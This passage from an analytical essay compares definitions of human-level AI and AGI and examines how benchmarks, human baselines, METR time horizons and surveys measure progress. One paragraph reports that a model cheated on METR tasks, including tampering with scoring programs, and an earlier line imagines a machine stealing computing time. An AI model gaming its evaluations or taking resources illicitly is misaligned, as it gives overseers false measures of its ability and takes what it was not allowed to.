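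It is easier to say when a task was demonstrated than when it became feasible. If a company could train a model to do tax audits but never does, two judges could disagree about whether AI can do tax audits. Muehlhauser allowed six months of training, which is one way to settle this.

### Any cost, or the cost of a human

Grace distinguished human level at any cost from human level at the cost of a human. She thought the first could plausibly come years earlier and should be much less exciting economically.

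AI Impacts illustrates the any-cost meaning with an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. No employer would want it, but a government that heard about it might still change its policies, because it would prove that such a machine is possible, and because costs tend to fall. This helps explain why AI Impacts uses the any-cost meaning for questions about how people will react. It also uses this meaning when asking whether a system might acquire resources illicitly, perhaps because a machine that steals computing time doesn't pay for it.

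Questions about jobs and economic growth need the human-cost meaning, since an employer compares the machine's cost with a salary. The machine also has to work in the same situations as a person, so one that takes a week to answer a customer's phone call isn't a substitute at any price. AI Impacts also uses the human-cost meaning for an intelligence explosion that comes from legitimate AI development. That seems less certain, because a company racing its rivals might pay ten times a researcher's salary for a machine that does the same research, if the machine could work all night and the company could copy it.

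The time between the first human-level system and one as cheap as a human worker is hard to estimate. AI Impacts noted that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short gap. But some do cost more, and an early system could also be much slower than a person. The gap also depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI allows a system to cost up to 10,000 times as much as a worker. A system at that limit would take about 13 years to become as cheap as the worker if its cost halved every year, but only four if its cost fell tenfold every year. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when the first such system will run and still differ by nine years on when it will be as cheap as a worker.

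### Six definitions compared

The best-known definitions differ on these points. Nilsson's 2005 employment test, as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, requires programs to be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and measures progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. He gave the job classifications in America's Job Bank as an example of a suitable list. "Acceptably" is a lower standard than the median worker's performance, since half the workers in any occupation fall below the median and most of them keep their jobs.

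Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson slightly differently, as saying that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". This differs from the employment test, which is about jobs, because a machine could do most of the tasks in every job without being able to do any job from start to finish.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the term "human-level" when they surveyed experts because they found the notion elusive and thought it generated resistance. They asked instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has to do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human is. The complaint was fair, because a typical human has no training in surgery, so on a literal reading a machine could qualify as a surgeon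 by doing no worse than an untrained person. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon. They acknowledged that it might have been better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people have.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes one of its questions as much like Müller and Bostrom's but with a "refined" definition of HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the results, replaces "most professions" with "every task" and "at least as well" with "better", and adds that the machines must cost less than workers. Under the full wording on AI Impacts' page, respondents were also to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. This probably also excludes diners' preference for human waiters. Forecasts of "HLMI" from the two surveys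 therefore refer to very different events.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which humans, or whether "most" refers to hours, jobs or money. It doesn't exclude physical work, although Morris and colleagues infer from the 2021 closure of the company's robotics division that OpenAI didn't intend to include it. They also think that a definition based on economic value implies that someone has to deploy the system. That isn't obvious, because a system could outperform people at such work in a trial. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new statement of principles puts less weight on AGI, so a forecaster who uses the charter's definition should give its date.

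Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with five levels of performance:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does far better on some. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging. They consider Competent AGI the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI, but they place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at Exceptional. People often treat these definitions as interchangeable. Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks count as "most", but they expect the right figure to be very high, though probably below 100%, because people have gaps too.

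The last of the six is based on mental abilities instead of jobs. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, requires an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Not stated | Jobs people ordinarily perform | Acceptable | Not stated |
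| Müller and Bostrom: HLMI | A typical human | Most professions | At least as good | Not stated |
| AI Impacts: HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Better | Lower than workers' |
| OpenAI: charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Better | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks | At least 50th percentile | Not stated |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | At least as good on all | Not stated |

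Only the AI Impacts definition mentions cost. Read literally, the other five include human-level AI at any cost, so we can't tell from any of them alone when machines will replace workers.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* goes further than the others in making its definition measurable. It starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on ability tests. Hendrycks and his co-authors take ten broad abilities and give each 10 points, so a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. They divide each ability's points among narrower skills. Within reasoning, for example, finding the rule behind a pattern is worth four points and working out what other people know is worth two.

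| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have overtaken both of these, but the scores still show how the method works. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, such as what a user said the day before.

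The reference is more demanding than it sounds, because the paper explains that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the tests, which is more than having a college degree. One sample question requires integration by parts, which many well-educated adults can't do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this kind of definition for naming a precise reference group and building on established tests. It adds that AI researchers later made discretionary choices in adapting the tests to machines, weighting them and certifying the result, and that they should disclose those choices.

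Weighting the abilities equally is one of these choices, and Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. But changing one weight doesn't move the total much. GPT-5 would score 52% if memory storage counted double, and 61% if mathematics did.

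Changing the way the scores are combined matters more. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. He uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

- s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each as a percentage of its maximum.
- p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one.
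- M(p) is the resulting overall score.

When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest scores. For two scores of 90 and 10, these three averages are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati's final measure is the mean of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% he uses for GPT-5 is one point above the paper's total.

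Fourati's measure also includes an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but a replacement a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. The result is also very sensitive to the weakest ability. In a case Fourati simulates, GPT-5's memory storage score rises from 0% to 30%, which would raise its ordinary average by three points and its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

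All of these averages reach 100% only when all ten abilities do, so the choice among them doesn't change when AGI arrives. It does change how close AGI appears now, so a forecaster who extrapolates from 27% and 57% is relying on one particular average to measure the remaining distance.

A more basic objection is that the tests were designed for people. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that designers of human tests assume the test-takers share basic features of human intelligence. If a person can recall a shopping list the next day, we can infer a lot about the rest of their memory, but a machine might pass the same test by saving the list in a text file. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a false impression of generality.

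Davis also notes that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over what a person did, so human-level scores may not predict whether a machine is useful. *A Definition of AGI* largely accepts this limit, giving up a direct link to the economy in exchange for a clear reference point. It doesn't claim to predict automation, and it uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and cheaply than people.

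### One system, ten occupations

To see how far the definitions differ, suppose an economy has ten occupations. An AI system matches the median worker in eight of them and does worse in the other two. It matches experts in three of the eight, and it costs less than a worker in five of the ten.

A system that can do eight out of ten occupations is clearly not HLMI by AI Impacts' definition, because it isn't better than workers at every task. It probably is by Müller and Bostrom's, since eight out of ten is most and their definition doesn't consider cost. But if they meant the professions that most working people have, the answer depends on how many people work in each one. The system fails if the two remaining occupations employ 60% of the workforce.

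The system scores at least 80% on Nilsson's test. It could score higher, because it might do the last two jobs acceptably despite being worse at them than the median worker.

OpenAI's charter requires the system to outperform people, but in five of the eight occupations the system only equals the median worker, and it does better in the other three. Three out of ten isn't most, but if those three are by far the best paid, they could account for most of the economic value. We would also need to know how autonomous the system is.

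For Morris and colleagues, whether the system is a Competent AGI depends on which occupations it fails at. If it fails only at physical ones, such as plumbing and bricklaying, it matches the median in every non-physical occupation and qualifies, provided it can also learn new skills. If it fails at non-physical ones, such as accountancy and law, it probably falls short, because it matches the median in 80% or less of non-physical occupations, which is unlikely to be the "very high" share they have in mind.

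We can't tell whether the system meets the standard in *A Definition of AGI*, because we can't work out the ten ability scores from how well it does these jobs. It might do all eight using search tools and long notes and still score zero on memory storage.

We can infer less than we might expect from the system being cheaper than workers in five occupations. If those five include the two it does badly, employers might replace workers in those two, as with the cheap haircuts, and keep workers in jobs that the system does just as well but at a higher cost.

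### A reference that moves

People's performance also changes over time, mostly because their tools do. For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues addressed this by giving their imaginary experts the technology of 2010, but none of the six definitions above includes a date. AI Impacts specifies that the machines are unaided, but not whether the workers are. Read literally, its definition requires a machine working alone to beat a person who has a computer and may be using AI.

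Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people AI is compared with should be allowed to use tools, including AI, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety technology, because that is the realistic alternative. This comparison makes sense for a safety regulator but is awkward for a long-range forecaster, who has to predict how good both driver-assistance technology and self-driving cars will become.

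The list of jobs can change too. Suppose machines take over the five occupations in which our system is cheaper, all of which are among the eight it does well, and these no longer count as jobs people ordinarily perform. Five occupations remain, and the system can do three of them. Its score on Nilsson's test falls from 80% to 60%, although it is as capable as before. Within an occupation, the workers who stay might be the best ones, which would raise the median. Wages could also fall as machines compete for the work, making "more cheaply than human workers" harder to satisfy.

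The human baseline can also fall. Morris and colleagues list loss of skill through over-reliance among the risks of using AI as a tool. If accountants forget how to work without AI, a machine can more easily outperform unaided accountants.

A forecaster can avoid these problems by fixing the comparison to one year, for example by comparing AI with the median accountant of 2026, who uses the tools of 2026. Human-level AI does have an advantage over superintelligence here, because researchers could test a sample of accountants this year and keep the results, although it is too late to test the experts of 2010. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for a fixed reference of this kind. But the reference becomes less relevant every year, because an employer in 2040 will compare the machine with the accountants of 2040.

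### Conflicting values and stipulated definitions

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think more careful wording won't resolve these disagreements, because people want different things from AI, and that researchers should treat the disputes about AGI as "signals of conflicting values". For example, a definition based on economically valuable work gives no weight to looking after a sick parent at home, and whether it should is not a technical question. They say such definitions reduce complex social and scientific considerations to economic metrics. They want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal and to pursue many specific goals instead.

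They also consider the opposing view that AGI is a good goal and just needs a better definition, citing Morris and colleagues as a thoughtful attempt to provide one. They reply that people often want AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They add that the term encourages hype however well anyone defines it.

This argument is about what researchers should aim for, and forecasters can stipulate a definition without settling it. METR, for example, reviews several definitions and then uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. Someone who thinks this is a poor goal, or who cares more about unpaid work, can still estimate when AI will reach it. Stipulating a definition also follows the critics' first recommendation, which is to use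 highly specific language.

Values matter again in choosing a definition. A trade union and a defence ministry could agree on a date for every row of the table above and still need different rows. The union would want to know when machines will be cheaper than its members, while the ministry might care about a system that only a government could afford.

Stipulated definitions also tend to get lost when people repeat a forecast. METR's sentence is too long to fit in a headline with "AGI by 2032", so readers supply their own meaning and may think they agree when they don't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the "illusion of consensus", and a forecaster can prevent it only if the definition is short enough to repeat along with the date.

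## Measuring human-level performance on specified tasks

According to premise 2, researchers can specify tasks and score performance on them. To score a vaguely defined ability, they have to choose the tasks, the people to compare the AI with, the conditions both work under, a pass mark and a judge.

For example, some developers claim that AI forecasts world events as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two rounds of questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, while the superforecaster median was 0.111. These are Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, so lower is better. The scoring was based on actual events rather than a judge's opinion.

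The system answered questions that had already resolved, so a web search could turn up the answers. Its developers found that this affected 1.65% of search results. In August 2025 they also tested it on 64 live markets, but they compared it with market prices instead of superforecasters, and they acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to show which was more accurate. So even with a clear task and an impartial judge, we don't know whether the system has reached the level of the best human forecasters.

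### Metaculus's four tests

A Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" uses the same approach for general ability. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defines AGI as a single software system that can do four things:

- **Conversation:** reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
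- **Common sense:** score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy.
- **Mathematics:** reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
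- **A video game:** learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus says a typical college-educated person could easily do all of this, but that slightly overstates what such a person can do, because one of the tasks is to score at the 75th percentile on the SAT, and three quarters of SAT takers score below that.

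The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This rules out a bundle of four specialised programs. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developers can settle the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

Determining which criteria AI has met is surprisingly hard. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a claim, repeated by the business professor Ethan Mollick from Stefan Schubert, that GPT-4.5 had met the conversation criterion, GPT-3 the common-sense one and GPT-4 the mathematics one, so that only the game criterion remained. But the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria, and these are three different models. The article also gives GPT-4's mathematics result as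 roughly 75% accuracy, which isn't the same as the 75th percentile.

Current models can probably reach the required scores in common sense and mathematics. However, developers rarely publish their training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten SAT exams. A model could therefore get every mathematics question right and still fail the criterion, or meet it without anyone outside the company being able to confirm it.

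The question was still open on 26 October 2026, when Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 and a 25th percentile of 23 September 2026, a month in the past. Forecasters thus gave about a 25% chance that the event had already happened, which is possible because the official date is the day someone first publicly describes the system, even if the judges approve it later. Some forecasters, however, may not have updated their forecasts.

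### What happened to the Loebner Prize

The conversation criterion is the most outdated. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a forum post, reconstructs the contest's rules from archived pages. The finals had four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver.

According to the post, this is the hardest of the four criteria because judges can target any weakness they find. A program can also reveal that it isn't human by showing too much knowledge. If a judge asks for the population of Norway, an exact answer looks less human than "no idea".

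Chance also has a large effect on the result. Judges could only guess between a person and a perfect imitation, so the imitation would fool each judge half the time. It would fool at least two of the four judges in 69% of contests (11 out of 16) and miss the silver medal in the other 31%. Even a program that seemed completely human therefore couldn't pass this test "reliably" in a single contest.

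The contest last ran in this form in 2018. The 2019 version had no panel of judges and no human competitors, and then the prize ended. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened that September and attracted five forecasters before Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" about a month later. The question on weakly general AI remains valid because it only requires a test "of the type" that would win the prize, but someone now has to decide which tests are of that type.

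In one experiment, participants picked GPT-4.5 as the real person 73% of the time when it had instructions to act human. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction-market question, called this strong evidence that AI would soon pass a full Turing test but noted that the conversations lasted only five minutes. The Loebner finals allowed 25 minutes per round, and the Manifold question requires at least two hours. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test.

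Question writers can avoid depending on a prize by describing the test itself. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) does this in its title, and in October 2025 its forecast was May 2029.

### An exam with no fixed questions

The Metaculus question *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) describes a two-hour exam set by three expert interviewers, rather than naming specific tests. The interviewers give the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. They choose questions that favour the students. A disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing who wrote them, and the machine passes if it outscores at least two of the students.

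If interviewers choose the questions at the time of the exam, developers can't train a machine on them in advance. The exam also won't become outdated, because interviewers in 2035 can ask about whatever machines do badly in 2035. But a forecaster then has to predict how difficult the questions will be as well as how good the machines will be.

Three students are also a very small sample. A machine exactly as good as they are would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places, so it would pass half the time. If several developers held their own exams, one of their machines would probably soon pass by luck.

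The students may use the internet but not help from other people. The machine being tested is assumed to be unavailable online, but the rules don't exclude other AI systems. Read literally, they would allow a student to copy another chatbot's answers. In that case, the machine would have to beat the best AI available to the public.

Finally, forecasters have to assume that someone will hold the exam. If no one does, even a person who could see everything up to 2040 would have no result to report. Despite these problems, the roughly 2,800 forecasters on the question gave parity a 96% chance in November 2025.

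### Who the humans are

"Human-level" performance on a test has no meaning until someone has measured how people do on it. A human baseline is the measured performance of a sample of people on the tasks given to an AI. To interpret one, we need to know who the people were, how many took part, how the researchers recruited and paid them, how long they had, and which tools they could use. Pay is easy to overlook, but people who earn a fixed fee have little reason to spend another hour on a hard problem, and a bonus for finishing quickly may make them careless.

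*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure how people and AI differ. This undermines many claims of "superhuman" performance, although it doesn't show that they are false.

Reporting standards can help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers should report how many people were in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and justify whatever they compare the AI with instead.

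Some researchers borrow baselines from earlier studies, which saves money but introduces differences of this kind. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark based on psychology experiments, has 31 baselines at one of its levels. Its developers calculated 24 from other researchers' participant data, took three from published statistics and set four themselves. None of the participants had done the benchmark's own version of the tasks. In one task, the new images are probably easier to recognise than the original photographs, so an AI could beat the "human" score and still do worse than people would on the same images.

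The choice of statistic also matters. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, commenters on Manifold point out that 100% means matching the second-best human on each level. That player may differ from level to level, so probably no single person would score 100%. An AI that scores 60% could therefore be far better than an ordinary person, though people who hear the score might assume it is far worse.

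Another Manifold question counts an AI's score only if the AI has no systematic advantage over the people in the baseline, such as internet access they didn't have or several attempts with automatic grading. It also includes a "human cost parity" condition, which most definitions of human-level AI in the last section leave out.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR doesn't set one pass mark. It measures the length of task that an AI can complete, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The result is called a time horizon, and METR publishes it for new models in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method has five steps:

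1. Collect tasks, mostly in software, that range from seconds to many hours of human work.
2. Have skilled people do each task, and use the average time of the successful attempts as its length.
3. Have the AI attempt the same tasks, and record which ones it completes.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the AI's chance of success against the logarithm of task length.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

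The curve can be written as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- P(t) is the AI's chance of completing a task of length t.
- t is how long the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the 50% time horizon, because P(t) is one half when t equals h.
- b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply that b is about 0.58, which means that doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. We can then work out the horizon for other success rates:

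| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The last row shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on the curve keeping its shape far from the 50% point. But it shows why "Opus 4.5 can do five-hour tasks" is misleading. The model fails half of those tasks, and an employer who needs 99% reliability could hardly use it alone for anything. A 50% success rate may still be very useful if someone can check the work with little effort.

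The success rate also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice as long at 50% but only two minutes longer at 80%.

These figures also depend on the set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and the one for Opus 4.5 by 11%. The ratio of Opus 4.5's time horizon to GPT-5's at 50% success fell from about 2.1 to about 1.5, although neither model had changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

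### Extrapolating the trend

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. For models since 2023, it puts the doubling time at 131 days on the new tasks and 165 days on the old ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies can't keep rapidly increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for long.

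This scale attracts forecasters because its doubling time is steady. Most benchmarks give a percentage, which can't rise above 100% and is little help in predicting what comes next. Hours have no upper limit, and a ten-hour task still takes people ten hours however good AI gets, at least if they keep using the same tools. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so a forecaster can extend it.

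Suppose the target is a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks when it came out in November 2025, so the target was five doublings away. AI would reach it in September 2027 if each doubling takes 131 days, and in early 2028 if each takes 165 days. The same projection can't be made for superintelligence, because nobody can say how many doublings away it is.

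The horizons are less certain than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data because METR treats the time humans take on each task as exact, even when it is an average of very few attempts or, if nobody succeeded, an estimate. METR's averages also leave out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter. Including them raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

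The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying every human time by 2.3 moves the whole line up without changing its slope. At 131 days per doubling, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about five months. It would be more serious if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, since this could distort the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

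Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so models crossed most of this range between those dates. Some of the apparent speed of progress in that period may have come from how little the tasks in this range differ in difficulty. That doesn't explain the large gains since, because Fithian found that the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time is close to linear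 outside this range.

### Running out of tasks

By 2026, the best models had become too good for METR's tests. METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, the data don't show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

Longer tasks are hard to add. Second Thoughts pointed out in 2023 that timing a person on a one-month task takes a person-month for each data point, and that solutions may leak into AI training data once someone publishes the task. It also said that tasks should be long because they require planning and revision. Correcting every spelling mistake in a huge program might take a month, but it would consist of thousands of tiny tasks.

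Cheating by models makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting them as successes rather than failures gives a longer horizon. At 131 days per doubling, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about 20 months of progress. A forecasting question about whether AI had reached a 100-hour time horizon could therefore have resolved either way on this one model.

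It isn't obvious which figure is right. An AI that tampers with the scoring program hasn't done the task, so the attempt shouldn't count as a success. But the AI might have been able to do the task honestly, and counting the attempt as a failure assumes it couldn't. Employers might reasonably prefer the lowest figure, because they don't benefit from faked work.

METR published an update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines abilities that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker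 at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

Forecasters who use METR's figures also depend on METR to keep producing them. METR warns that it may take some time to measure a new model, or skip it, because its capacity is limited.

### When the score depends on the set-up

Even a test with clear tasks and a good baseline can give one model very different scores depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and manages what it can remember. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that had memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

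The standard harness is better for comparing models, and the foundation uses its score for that purpose. But people who want to know what AI can do might prefer the higher score, since customers can use OpenAI's features. If a question about when AI will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't specify a harness, the answer is ambiguous, because Astra reaches 90% with OpenAI's features but not with the standard harness.

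Benchmarks sometimes mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, with automated tests to check each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that always wrote correct code could therefore still lose points on these problems, which make up about one in six of the whole set.

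The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would make their scores too high. We can't assume the two errors cancel out, because they affect different problems and different models. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, since the tests for new problems also need checking.

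Forecasters who had predicted a score on SWE-bench Verified could still check whether they were right, because their questions specified a number and a date and the benchmark was graded automatically. These questions would easily pass the clairvoyance test, but forecasters would learn less from the result than they had hoped about how well AI writes software.

### From the test to the job

Even a test without errors may be a poor measure of how well AI does real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart overstates what AI can do. Using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that it completes much shorter tasks in practice than benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, he says, the time horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted.

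His explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark, so they choose ones with a definite right answer. But much of a researcher's job is deciding what to do, working with incomplete instructions, and noticing wrong results that no test detects.

Naam's figures are also an imperfect measure of ability, because employees choose which tasks to give an AI. They may give it short tasks out of habit or because long ones are hard to check. They may also give it harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate. The gap he describes is probably real, but its size depends on these choices.

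METR's November update offers more direct evidence because some of its tasks were designed to test judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's staff then scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks resemble a researcher's work much more than programming puzzles do, but the scores depend on what a particular group of experts finds useful. A different group might be more generous, and nobody could rerun the test ten years later with the same judges.

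Choosing which tasks to measure involves Tetlock's trade-off between rigour and relevance. A programming problem with an automatic test gets the same score whoever runs the test, but it covers a small part of one occupation. The task of designing a useful evaluation covers more of what people mean by intelligence, but someone has to decide what "useful" means. Second Thoughts describes a similar pattern in older forecasts, where AI often beat expectations on games and exams but repeatedly fell short on self-driving cars.

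Researchers can partly make up for this by using many narrow tasks, as METR does, but the tasks have to vary in the right ways. If a thousand tasks all have clear instructions and automatic scoring, the results can't show how an AI performs without them.

Metaculus has a more demanding question about general AI, but people disagree about whether it solves this problem. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets them bet on whether a system could meet all of its criteria without really being AGI. The market's creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI. Only seven people had traded when the price stood at 76%, so that figure is weak evidence. But the market shows what the criteria leave out, because its creator still has to judge personally whether a system that meets them is what people wanted to forecast.

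## How forecasts of human-level milestones have turned out

In 2023, AI researchers gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. Nobody can check either forecast yet. Premise 4 holds that a forecast is useful only if someone can tell whether it came true, but this leaves open whether a well-defined target makes forecasts more accurate. The 69-year gap between the two dates is a reason to doubt that it does. The dates for some narrower forecasts have already passed.

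### Tasks and occupations

Both dates come from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is about tasks, while the other is about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions.

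An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. In all four rounds, respondents put it more than half a century later:

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
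| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

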